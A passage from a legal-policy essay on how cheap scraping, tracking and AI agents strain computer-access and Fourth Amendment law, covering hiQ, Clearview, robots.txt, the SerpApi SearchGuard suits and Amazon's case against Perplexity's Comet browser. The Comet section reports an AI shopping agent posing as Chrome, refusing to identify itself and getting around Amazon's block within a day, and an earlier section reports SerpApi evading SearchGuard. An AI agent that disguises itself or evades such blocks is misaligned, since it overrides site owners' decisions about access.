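Scrapers can pass this test more easily as computers improve. SerpApi, a company that sells copies of Google's search results, sends Google hundreds of millions of automated queries a day by Google's estimate, according to PPC Land's *Google sues SerpApi over search scraping in copyright lawsuit* (2025). Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) puts that at 1.5 to 6.5 percent of Google's traffic. SerpApi sends at least 2,000 times as many queries as Bidder's Edge did, but its share of the traffic may be about the same, since Bidder's Edge accounted for at most 1.53 percent of eBay's requests. Google's suit did not include a trespass claim.

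A trespass claim also depends on damage to the website's computers, but most people who object to scraping, such as the people who appear on the site and the competitors of whoever buys the copy, care about how much the scraper took. A program that loads one page a million times an hour may do real damage and take almost nothing, while a slower one can copy the whole site without doing any damage.

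### Hacking law

Site owners turned to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act partly because it does not require harm to the machine. An owner could send a scraper a letter withdrawing permission and argue that any later visit was "without authorization". Facebook had won with this argument against the company Power Ventures, though that case involved password-protected accounts.

*Van Buren*, the police sergeant's case, made the argument harder. The government claimed that the sergeant exceeded his access by breaking his department's rules on using the database. Barrett pointed out that most employers have similar rules, so under that theory an employee who read the news on a work computer would be committing a federal crime. Under her "gates-up-or-down" test, such rules do not matter.

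The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had to apply that test to scraping in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and used them to tell employers which workers were likely to leave. In 2017 LinkedIn demanded by letter that hiQ stop and began blocking its programs. hiQ, whose business depended on the data, sued and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until trial. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2019. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*, and the Ninth Circuit reached the same result in April 2022.

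The judges divided computers into those that anyone may use without permission, those that require permission the user has, and those that require permission the user lacks. They thought that "without authorization" probably describes only the last kind. A public profile is the first kind, so LinkedIn had no permission to withdraw, and neither its letter nor its blocking changed that. LinkedIn told the court that it stopped about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day, but the number did not affect whether a page was public.

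LinkedIn also argued on behalf of its members, more than 50 million of whom had at some point used a setting that kept the site from announcing changes to their profiles. Many presumably did so to keep their employers from noticing that they were looking for work, and hiQ was selling employers much the same information. The judges saw little evidence that people who made their profiles public expected them to stay private. They put more weight on the danger of letting a few companies decide who may use data they had collected from the public. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) quotes the judges' warning about "information monopolies that would disserve the public interest".

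The judges who ruled for hiQ noted that site owners could still sue for trespass, breach of contract, copyright infringement and other wrongs, and LinkedIn did. In November 2022 the trial judge, Edward Chen, held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and by having contractors create fake accounts. The next month hiQ, which had largely gone out of business, accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

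Scraping and police tracking had both become cheap, but courts widened the category of "search" to cover a month of GPS data and narrowed the category of unauthorized access to exclude most copying of public pages. This is probably because the two categories have different consequences. Calling something a search usually means the police need a warrant, whereas calling something unauthorized access can send a person to prison, and a rule broad enough to catch hiQ could have caught people who merely ignored a website's terms. *Van Buren* concerned a single lookup, so cheap scraping did not lead the Supreme Court to narrow the act, but the Ninth Circuit had to decide how far the narrowing went in a case about scraping.

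That left the act with no intermediate category. A machine may commit a crime by getting past a password to read one page, but not by reading a billion public pages.

### Terms of service

Contract law looks better suited to the problem because a site's owner can limit volume in the terms of use. By late 2024 the terms of X, formerly Twitter, demanded $15,000 for every million posts that anyone viewed in a day beyond the first million. But terms bind only people who have agreed to them, and scrapers can avoid agreeing by never logging in.

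Meta faced the same problem in *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), which also came before Chen. Bright Data had held Facebook and Instagram accounts, and the terms for both barred automated collection. Chen read those terms as governing what people do as users of the services, and someone who reads a public page while logged out is in the same position as a visitor without an account. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped anything while logged in, so Chen ruled for Bright Data. Meta dropped the case a month later.

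In *X v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup held that federal copyright law overrode, or preempted, X's claims over the copying of its users' posts. Users own what they post and X holds only a non-exclusive license, so X could not sue for copyright infringement. It sued instead for breach of contract and other state-law wrongs, seeking to control who could copy the posts and at what price. Alsup thought this would let X set up a private copyright system that competed with the one Congress wrote, under which posts may be free to copy because they contain only facts or because the copying is fair use. Like Intel's, X's trespass claim failed because X had not shown that its servers were harmed.

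Preemption is a strange result for the people who wrote the posts. They might be able to sue over their own words, but few have any reason to sue over one post among millions, and X, which does have a reason, has no right to sue. Alsup's concern was still valid, because if terms of service could stop all copying, X could bar a rival from collecting facts that nobody owns.

Platforms can respond to scraping by restricting access to their pages. In the summer of 2023, Twitter blamed scrapers for heavy traffic and temporarily required visitors to log in to read posts. It also limited accounts without a paid subscription to 600 posts a day. Requiring a login makes a site's terms enforceable as a contract and creates an access barrier that hacking law can protect. But restrictions meant for scrapers also affect people who only want to read.

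### Clearview AI

In these cases a website sued a company that copied its pages, but Clearview AI harmed people who were not parties to any such dispute. In January 2020 the *New York Times* reported that Clearview had copied about three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and other sites. Its software turns each face into a list of numbers, with similar lists for photographs of the same person. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and get other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from.

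Often the people in those photographs had not posted them. Anyone could have looked at the photographs one at a time, but before face search, a person usually had to know someone's name to find their pictures, so somebody photographed in a crowd or at a friend's wedding was hard to identify from the picture alone. This is close to the practical obscurity that the Supreme Court recognized in rap sheets.

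Several of the platforms sent Clearview letters demanding that it stop. After *hiQ*, a threat to sue under the hacking statute would have been weak where the pages were public. A trespass claim would have required strain on the servers, and Clearview could have copied one photograph per page without causing any. Neither claim was about the people in the photographs.

Privacy regulators found a better legal category by classifying the faceprints Clearview made from the photographs. European data protection law treats data that identifies someone by their face as a special category, which companies may process only with explicit consent or under a narrow exception. The regulators did not accept that posting a photograph amounts to publishing one's faceprint. France's regulator agreed that people who post photographs online can expect strangers to see them, but did not think they could expect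 a company to use the photographs to build a face search for police. France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Canadian privacy commissioners had found in 2021 that social media photographs fell outside an exception for "publicly available" information, which covered sources such as magazines and newspapers.

Clearview has no European offices and argued that these laws did not reach it. The fines did not stop it, and by the time of the Dutch decision its collection had grown to more than 30 billion images. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 had more effect. It requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face, and it lets individuals sue. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued under it in 2020. Clearview replied that analyzing public photographs was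 free speech, but the judge allowed the case to go ahead. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States. A separate class action ended in 2025. Clearview could not afford to pay in cash, so the class received a 23 percent stake in the company, and its members gain if the business does well.

A single faceprint made without consent is enough to violate either the Illinois statute or the European rule, so courts applying them don't have to decide how much collection is too much, as they do under the mosaic theory. But both also cover harmless uses. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit under the Illinois statute over a feature that suggested which friends to tag in photographs. In 2025 an Alberta judge agreed that Clearview was subject to the province's privacy law, but found the law's limits on using public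 information too broad because they would also stop ordinary search engines from indexing the web.

### robots.txt and AI crawlers

Search engines had been copying the web for years with little opposition, largely because of a convention that the engineer Martijn Koster proposed in 1994. A site owner places a plain text file named robots.txt at the site's address. The file lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should stay out of. Crawlers that follow the convention fetch this file first and obey it.

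A robots.txt file cannot make a crawler do anything. A crawler follows the file only if a programmer has written code for that, and otherwise it loads the pages as usual. The formal standard, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2022, says the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The file is unlikely to make a contract by itself, because a crawler's operator need not agree to it or even know about it. In a suit by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI, a federal judge in New York held in December 2025 that the file does not control access, any more than a sign asking people to keep off the grass controls access to a lawn.

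The convention worked because both sides gained from it. Whyte noted in 2000 that the major search engines respected the file, and sites mostly let them in because search engines sent visitors. A company that trains a language model on a page, or answers a question from it, may send no visitors. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that bots accounted for about 35 percent of its page views but at least 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. People tend to read popular pages, and Wikimedia stores copies of those around the world. Bots also read obscure pages, which its main servers have to fetch.

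Search agents raise the further question of whether robots.txt applies to visits made on a user's behalf. When someone asks Perplexity a question and its software opens a page to answer it, Perplexity treats the visit as the user's and generally does not apply the file. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to work in roughly this way, visiting its site only when a shopper made a request, but far more people now make such requests.

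Reddit, whose users have written nearly two decades of conversation that AI companies want, has used both old and new legal claims against scraping. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for breach of contract and trespass. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them, a number of visits that Bidder's Edge made in a day. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three scraping companies, including SerpApi, on different legal grounds.

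### Scraping as the breaking of a lock

Reddit's second suit relies on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress wrote mainly to stop piracy of things like DVDs and software. It forbids bypassing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A site owner who uses it doesn't have to show that the scraping harmed its servers or that the scraper agreed to any terms. Most copyright suits against AI developers are about whether training a model is fair use, but this one, as Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) pointed out, is about how the defendants got the data.

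In January 2025 Google began using SearchGuard, which sends a small program to any browser it doesn't recognize. A person's browser runs the program without the person noticing, while most automated systems fail. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) describes how SerpApi allegedly got around it by making its queries look human, and by solving the program's puzzle once and passing the result to many other browsers. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants took almost three billion pages of Google results containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit says it also set a trap, a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

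Google filed its own suit against SerpApi in December 2025. Federal judges on opposite coasts have now ruled on SerpApi's alleged evasion of the same system. Both rulings came at the stage where a judge assumes the allegations are true.

| | *Google v. SerpApi* (California) | *Reddit v. SerpApi* (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Does disguising automated queries count as bypassing? | Yes | Yes |
| Does SearchGuard protect copyrighted work? | Not in ordinary results, which are links and text from around the web | Plausibly, in the excerpts from Reddit posts |
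| Did the copyright owners authorize it? | Google did not show that they had | Plausibly, through Reddit's user agreement and its contract with Google |
| Position in late 2026 | Dismissed in July and again in November | Most of the bypassing claims are going ahead |

In the California case, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed the claims about results with no copyrighted content. Google rewrote its remaining claims to rely on its licenses for other people's material and its own privacy policy, but on November 9 she found those inadequate too. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful. She gave Google until November 30 to amend its complaint, or the case would end for good.

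The New York judge, Paul Engelmayer, ruled at the end of July. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), SerpApi and Perplexity argued that a system cannot control access to pages that any person can read. Engelmayer replied that SearchGuard treats people and programs differently, like a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for visitors. Perplexity had also argued that it could not be liable for merely buying scraped data, as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reported, but Engelmayer found it plausible that Perplexity had run the queries itself. He dismissed Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because copyright law preempted them, much as Alsup had with X's claims.

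Engelmayer's reasoning is hard to reconcile with *hiQ*, though the statutes differ. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as the Ninth Circuit reads it, a page that anyone can open has no barrier to access. Under section 1201 as Engelmayer reads it, the same page can have a barrier that admits people and blocks machines. Section 1201 is therefore the first tool in the sequence that addresses the change in scale, since it lets an owner admit individual readers and still refuse a program that reads for thousands of customers. But it works only if there is copyrighted material behind the barrier, so it may protect a joke on Reddit but not a list of home addresses.

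The damages for violating section 1201 also rest on the assumption that violations happen slowly. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of bypassing, which is reasonable for someone who breaks the lock on a few films. Novaknown reports SerpApi's calculation that the minimum, applied to Google's own count of queries, comes to $7.06 trillion. That implies about 35 billion acts by a company with revenue of a few million dollars a year. The fall in cost makes this rule too harsh on the person using the machine, whereas it made the rule on watching public roads too lenient.

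### Who should be able to stop a scraper

Site owners have a reasonable complaint even when scraping doesn't crash their sites. They pay to collect and serve material that others resell, and licensing that material is a business. Novaknown cites a reported figure of about $60 million a year for Google's deal with Reddit, and Engelmayer thought it plausible that SerpApi's tool had removed Perplexity's reason to sign a similar one. Scraping also affects users. Reddit lets people delete what they have written about illness, addiction or their families, but deletion protects them much less if a scraper has already sold a copy.

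Some of the companies making this complaint got rich by copying. Techdirt's *Google Built Its Empire Scraping The Web* makes this point about Google, and PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open* (2026) notes that Google's arguments resemble those that publishers use against it. Google can answer that it obeys robots.txt, while SerpApi disguised itself. This is a fair distinction in conduct, but it does not show that Google should control who may copy links to other people's pages.

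Researchers and journalists also need scraping to investigate platforms. Checking whether a platform shows housing advertisements to some races and not others requires looking at thousands of pages, often against the platform's wishes. The ACLU's brief, written with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, notes that ProPublica's reporting on Facebook's advertising tools came before a federal housing discrimination suit. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) warns against giving companies a veto over how the public uses information on their sites. For example, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped posts for a report on hate speech. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed the suit as an attempt to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.

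The ACLU's brief also quotes a 2018 ruling that scraping is "merely a technological advance", like using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. This is a weak general defense, for the same reason that Rehnquist's comparison of a beeper with a perfect pursuit was weak. A tape recorder captures one conversation more accurately, while a scraper can capture all of them, as Clearview did. The ACLU has fought Clearview and defended scrapers, and its positions are consistent only if the wrong lies in what a scraper does with the copies. The Knight Institute has accordingly proposed that Congress protect research that is in the public interest and preserves privacy. That would make the researcher's purpose legally relevant. *Van Buren* kept purpose out of the hacking statute because it would have been dangerous there, but purpose is safer as a ground for excusing people than for convicting them.

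Site owners are making scraping expensive again without waiting for court rulings. In September 2025 Google removed a setting that let software request a hundred search results at once, so tools that track search rankings had to make ten requests instead of one. PPC Land reports that this raised the cost of complete results tenfold for Semrush, which sells such a tool. When another company, DataForSEO, found a workaround that cut costs by 80 percent, Google blocked it within five days. According to Novaknown, SerpApi charges $9 to $25 per thousand searches, so a researcher who needs a million pages of results would pay at least $9,000.

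## Whether falling cost explains the failures

The cost argument grew out of cases about following cars, so it was bound to fit them. The argument is that courts accepted a rule because the conduct was rare, and the conduct was rare because it was expensive. Technology has since removed the expense, so the original reasons for the rule no longer hold. Company records, license plate readers and scraping are harder tests of this argument.

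| Field | What became cheap | By how much | What the old category allowed | What has replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | Following one car for a month | $184,800 to $240, or 770 times | Watching anyone on public roads, for any length of time | Attaching a tracker is a search |
| Company records | Keeping a log of where every customer goes | No earlier price, because nobody kept such logs | Obtaining whatever a customer had shared with a company | Obtaining phone location records is a search; bank records are as before |
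| Plate readers | Noting every car that passes 75 places in Norfolk | About $90,000 a day in agents' pay, which cameras save | Recording any one sighting, any number of times | Judges disagree |
| Scraping | Reading 615 million public profiles | About $74 million in wages, against an asking price of $860,000 | Reading any public page | Login walls, contract claims, section 1201 |

Two of these figures are rough. The Norfolk estimate assumes one agent at each camera site around the clock, at the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani use. The scraping estimate assumes one minute of reading per profile, at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. It comes to 86 times what Bright Data asked for its records.

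The falling-cost argument has to be changed for company records, because getting them never took the police much work. Agents who wanted Mitch Miller's bank records in 1973 needed two subpoenas. Instead, the companies' cost of making and storing records fell. The third-party doctrine let the police have whatever a company held, so as companies kept more records, the police could get more with about the same work.

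With plate readers, the last step is in dispute. Nobody doubts that a city could not afford to post an officer at 75 intersections day and night. But Judge Davis, who ruled for Norfolk, thought the old reasons still applied to the cameras because their record has so many gaps.

Falling cost explains the scraping failures least well, because copying web pages was cheap almost as soon as there were web pages. The robots.txt convention dates from 1994, and Bidder's Edge was sending eBay 100,000 queries a day by the end of that decade. The law therefore had no long period in which to settle around slow human readers. The Ninth Circuit also knew how many scrapers LinkedIn was blocking when it adopted its rule on public pages, so it did not assume that readers were slow. The main change between Bidder's Edge and Clearview was in what a copier could do with the copies.

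### Other changes that came with low cost

Phone location records became cheap, but they are also unusually revealing, hard to avoid creating, and retrospective. Any of these other features might be the real reason courts changed the rule. The Supreme Court's official summary of *Chatrie* combines low cost with retrospection, noting that the police can reconstruct people's movements in retrospect and "with no real effort".

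Comparing the cases partly separates the possible explanations. Access to past records can't be essential, because the tracker on Jones's Jeep recorded nothing from before agents attached it, and five justices still objected to a month of its data. It also can't be essential that people have no way to avoid creating the records, since Chatrie won even though he had switched on an optional service. How much the records reveal is a better explanation, because it accounts for *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the emails in *Warshak*, and the protection of whatever happens inside a home.

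But one comparison supports cost as the explanation. A team following a suspect in five cars for a month learns about as much as a GPS tracker does, yet five justices in *Jones* objected to the tracker, while the Court remarked that its earlier cases seemed to allow the team. If that remark is right, the difference in price explains the different treatment. The Supreme Court has never decided a case about such a team, though, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

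Bank records are a problem for any explanation based on a record's properties. They are cheap to get, retrospective, revealing and hard to avoid creating, yet the government still needs only a subpoena to obtain them. Precedent explains this better.

Kerr has proposed a rule that combines several of these ideas. According to *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a student note in the *Texas Law Review*, he thinks *Carpenter* should protect records that nobody could have collected before the digital age, that people create without a meaningful choice, and that tend to reveal intimate details of a person's life. The first condition is the extreme case of the cost argument, because it covers records that were once too expensive for any police force to collect. *Chatrie* has since made the second condition hard to maintain, at least for phones. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's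 Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr called the ruling surprising and said it might give people more privacy on their phones than in their homes.

### What lower courts counted after *Carpenter*

Roberts mentioned all of these considerations in *Carpenter* without ranking them, which left lower courts to choose among them. *The Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson 2022) covers all 857 federal and state judgments that applied the decision from June 2018 through March 2021. Of these, 399 applied it in substance to a Fourth Amendment search question, and 217 gave a yes-or-no answer on whether there had been a search. Tokson coded each by hand for the factors the judge mentioned and which side each factor favored.

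| Factor | Decisions that mention it | Yes-or-no rulings that relied on it for one side | Rulings for that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 116 | 77 | 71 (92%) |
| How revealing the data are | 93 | 70 | 69 (99%) |
| Whether disclosure was automatic | 61 | 46 | 44 (96%) |
| Whether people can avoid the technology | 36 | 16 | 15 (94%) |
| Cost of the surveillance | 34 | 15 | 13 (87%) |

A sixth factor, the number of people affected, came up in only 15 decisions, and several courts rejected it outright, which is odd if the worry is mass surveillance.

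The percentages in the last column are high for every factor, including cost, but they are weak evidence of what caused the rulings. *The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts* (Tokson, 2021) observed that judges tended to discuss the factors that influenced them and leave out the rest, even when the rest supported the same conclusion. A judge who has decided that there was a search will naturally mention that it was cheap. The first column is more informative. Judges mentioned the amount of data more than three times as often as its cost, and *The Aftermath of Carpenter v. United States* (Tokson, 2022), a short account of the same research, describes an emerging test made up of the first three factors in the table, which do not include cost.

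A defender of the cost argument can reply that the amount of data collected is a proxy for cost. Nobody could have collected the 12,898 location points in Carpenter's case by hand, so a judge struck by the quantity is reacting indirectly to the low cost of collection. Tokson makes the related point that we should worry about a government that can gather a great deal at very little cost, and recommends that courts consider cost more often because it is fairly simple to assess.

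The reply explains the broad change since 2018 but not the disagreements within it. The *Texas Law Review* note describes one court that found no search in two days of cell-site records and another that found a search in three days of records. A third court allowed less than three hours of live phone tracking. In *State v. Muhammad* (2019), the Washington Supreme Court held that locating a phone in real time was a search and refused to draw lines by duration. Tracking cost the police next to nothing in all four cases, so a difference in price can't explain why the judges disagreed. The *Muhammad* court did explicitly consider low cost, stressing that cheap tracking changes the relationship between the police and the public.

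The study ends in March 2021, and *Chatrie* has made part of it out of date. Judges who asked whether disclosure was automatic had ruled for the government in 38 of 46 decisions, often because the defendant had chosen to use a service. Kagan gave that choice little weight and refused to make protection depend on the amount of data. For phone location, then, two of the three factors in Tokson's test now matter much less, and how revealing the records are matters more. Cost has not replaced the weakened factors. The reported reasons for the plate-reader rulings of fall 2026 concern how much the cameras record and how completely, not what they save the police.

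### Costs that fell while the law stayed put

Falling cost alone does not seem to be enough to change a legal rule, or the rule for plate readers would have changed years ago. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, applied the *Carpenter* factors to various technologies in a table and concluded that police likely need a warrant to use plate readers, but noted that most courts had not required one.

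Cameras on utility poles are a clearer example. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), a federal appeals court in Chicago found no search, although three cameras had watched the outside of a man's home for about eighteen months. One agent watching for that long would have cost about $650,000 at Bankston and Soltani's rate. The court did not change the rule, even though a camera would easily pass their ten-times test, which they limit to location tracking.

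Falling cost also does not explain why using a thermal imager or a cell-site simulator to learn what is inside a home can be a search, since neither makes surveillance dramatically cheaper. In these cases the courts were protecting the home, which had legal protection long before the technology arrived.

Scraping is the most awkward counterexample to the cost argument because the Ninth Circuit narrowed the hacking statute, while the Supreme Court widened the category of a search. A theory that predicts change but not its direction isn't worth much. The cost argument can still hold here if it is limited to the claim that low cost made both categories work badly. The consequences of each category, a warrant requirement for a search and prison for hacking, probably decided whether judges widened or narrowed it.

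Selection bias is also a problem. Tracking, phone records, plate readers and scraping are well known because they led to litigation, while cheap fingerprint searches, which caused no such trouble, are easy to overlook. A fair test would start from every kind of conduct that became cheap and measure what proportion caused trouble. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the proportion could be small.

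### How long the old rules lasted

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| *Miller* (April 1976) | *Carpenter* (June 2018) | 42 years |
| The tracking of Jones (2005) | *Jones* (January 2012) | Over 6 years |
| The *Chatrie* warrant (June 2019) | *Chatrie* (June 2026) | 7 years |
| LinkedIn's letter to hiQ (2017) | The Ninth Circuit's second ruling (April 2022) | About 5 years |

The date of Jones's tracking comes from *Escaping Fourth Amendment Doctrine After Jones*, which places the warrant in 2005. The forty-two years overstate the Court's delay, because carriers had no phone location records to hand over in 1976. A fairer starting point is 1994, when Congress set the standard for police to get such records, and that still leaves twenty-four years. The other three delays are the time it takes to litigate a question to a high court. They would be much the same for a technology that had not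 become cheap, but a cheap one can spread widely in seven years.

Google was receiving thousands of geofence warrants a year long before the Supreme Court ruled on the practice. Many of the people whose data the police obtained in that time will never know it, and most of those who found out because prosecutors used the data against them can't do anything about it. Tokson found that in 144 of the 399 substantive decisions, courts applied the good-faith exception without deciding whether there had been a search. Most of these involved the collection of old cell-site records without a warrant, the practice *Carpenter* had condemned. Tokson expected hundreds of defendants to be convicted on such evidence. Tokson and Gentithes (2025), in *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception*, call the exception the most substantial obstacle for defendants whose rights the police have violated.

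This rewards departments that adopt a new technique before any court has considered it, because they can often keep the evidence even if the technique turns out to be illegal. The exception may also slow the courts. Kerr (2026), in *The Slowing of Fourth Amendment Law, and Now Advisory Opinions*, pointed out that the Supreme Court took up five cases on digital technology between 2010 and 2018 and then none for eight years. When it agreed to hear *Chatrie*, it left out the question of remedy, on which only one of fifteen appeals judges had sided with Chatrie. Kerr thought the long gap was related to how little Chatrie's victory achieved. The likely link is that defendants who cannot get evidence excluded have little reason to spend years arguing about whether a search occurred.

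While courts were still considering geofence warrants, Google helped write the procedure for them and made the officers in Chatrie's case narrow their request. For several years, a company did much of the work that the Fourth Amendment assigns to judges. Google then changed how it stored the data, which ended the practice eleven months before the justices ruled.

Legislators did less, though Virginia capped the storage of license plate records. Technical blocking was the main response to scraping and mattered more than the lawsuits. hiQ, for example, largely went out of business even though it kept winning on hacking law.

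These substitutes are quick, and they protect people who will never be defendants, which suppression rulings do badly. But they are easy to reverse, and the companies that design them have no obligation to the people they happen to protect.

### Courts or legislatures

Kerr's *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies* (2004) argued that legislatures should usually write the rules when technology is changing quickly, and that judges should hold back. Legislators can act before anyone has been harmed, hear from engineers as well as lawyers, and amend outdated rules. Judges see one set of facts, often years old, and are bound by precedent. Kerr also pointed out that most of the privacy Americans had in their electronic communications came from statutes. Alito similarly wrote in *Jones* that the best solution might be legislative.

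The law professor Daniel Solove answered the following year, in an exchange introduced by Balkinization's *The Fourth Amendment, New Technology, and Judicial Deference* (2005). Solove argued that Congress is also slow, that its privacy statutes are full of gaps, and that several of them don't let courts exclude illegally obtained evidence. He added that judges can learn about a technology from expert witnesses, and that a court that defers to Congress is also making a choice, since the police may then do as they like until Congress legislates.

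The record since then supports parts of both positions. Congress acted on phone records long before the Supreme Court, but the standard it chose in 1994 was lower than probable cause and was still in force when the Court imposed a stricter one. *Carpenter Fails to Cabin Katz as Miller Grinds to a Halt* notes that by then the United States had 396 million cell phone accounts for 326 million people. The House voted without dissent to fix the 180-day rule for email, but the rule survived. When Alito recommended legislation on GPS tracking, he conceded that Congress and most states had not passed any.

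Courts, however, make poor rules where the harm lies in quantity. Virginia's legislature could pick twenty-one days without explaining why twenty-two would be worse, but when Roberts picked seven days in *Carpenter*, a dissenting justice called the number arbitrary. Kagan's refusal to set any number doesn't help with cameras on a public road. Illinois's biometric law, passed in 2008, more than a decade before most people had heard of Clearview, remains the best example of lawmakers acting in time.

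So legislatures are the better choice for limits on volume and storage, but courts have no good reason to wait for them before deciding whether a search has occurred. Police have more influence in legislatures than suspects do. A ruling that something is a search also doesn't prevent lawmakers from adding detailed rules, as Congress did for wiretapping in 1968, the year after *Katz*. When the Court held in *Miller* and *Smith* that there was no search, Congress responded with weaker protections than a warrant.

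### A narrower claim

Courts have protected people from techniques that were not cheap, tolerated cheap ones for decades, and sometimes relaxed the law because a technique had become cheap. This evidence doesn't fully support the original argument, which treated low cost as the cause of the failures and assumed that a failed rule must give way.

Falling cost helps explain some of the failures. Some rules allow conduct without limiting how often it happens, and some of those relied on expense to keep it rare. When the conduct, or recording it, becomes much cheaper, such a rule will eventually cover cases that the reasons for it don't. Tracking and phone records fit this description well, license plate readers probably do, and web scraping fits only in part, because copying was never expensive for long. Whether and how the rule then changes depends mostly on how much the conduct reveals about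 people, how the legal category affects those within it, and whether anyone would gain enough from a ruling to spend five or more years getting one.

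## AI agents and the law of computer access

Online stores seldom limit how often customers may visit their own accounts or how fast they may shop. They have not needed to, because people click slowly and get bored. Permission to use an account is therefore another rule that allows conduct without limiting how often it happens, and it also leaves open whether the customer has to do the clicking. An AI agent in a browser uses the same links, buttons and forms as a person, so, as Educated Guesswork points out, it works on a site whether or not the owner wants it there.

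### Amazon's objection to Comet

Perplexity first tried shopping on Amazon for its customers in 2024, using a few Amazon accounts it managed itself. Amazon objected, and Perplexity agreed to stop, according to a letter Amazon's lawyer later sent Perplexity (Kaba 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). The Comet browser, which Perplexity launched in July 2025 and made free to everyone that October, uses the customer's own Amazon account instead.

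According to the EFF brief that the appeals court relied on for its account of the technology, Comet's Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but the customer's password stays on the customer's computer. After the customer logs in, Amazon sends the browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the customer on later visits. So when the Assistant clicks on a product, Amazon's servers receive a request from the customer's computer with the customer's cookie.

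Browsers also send a line of text called a user-agent string, which names the browser. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome. Amazon's terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, require any software acting on a customer's behalf to include "Agent/" and its name in the string, and to leave when Amazon asks. They also forbid agents from imitating human typing to hide what they are, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it*. Even agents that identify themselves may use only the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

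In August 2025 Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the Assistant, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the Assistant. In a letter Amazon sent on October 31, Kaba complained that Perplexity had released a new version of Comet that got around the block within 24 hours. Amazon sued four days after sending the letter.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But delivery apps used to list restaurants without asking, and California had to pass a law to stop them, which weakens the comparison. Perplexity replied that Amazon was more interested in showing people advertisements and sponsored results (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon does have a lot to lose if software views its pages in place of shoppers, since it took in $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

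### The March injunction and *Power Ventures*

On March 9, 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She barred the company from using AI agents in those accounts and ordered it to destroy the customer data it had obtained that way.

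Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a site that let people manage several social networks in one place. Facebook users gave Power access to their accounts, which it used to spread promotional messages. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP addresses, and Power switched to others. The Ninth Circuit held that after the letter Power needed Facebook's permission as well as the users', and that it had violated the CFAA by continuing without Facebook's.

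The judges in that case imagined someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can ban the visitor even if the friend has given permission. The analogy is persuasive when the visitor is dangerous, but less so when the bank bans the friend's accountant for ignoring the posters in the lobby. Amazon and Perplexity disagree about which of these visitors the Assistant resembles.

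According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026), Chesney counted the hours Amazon employees had spent developing tools to detect and block Comet toward the act's $5,000 loss threshold. If such hours count, a large company can easily meet the threshold by working to block almost any software, even if the software does no harm.

Perplexity asked for a $1 billion bond to cover its losses if the injunction proved wrong, but Chesney required none. Perplexity appealed the next day. The Ninth Circuit paused the order on March 17, the day it was due to take effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026), so the Assistant could keep shopping on Amazon during the appeal.

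### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

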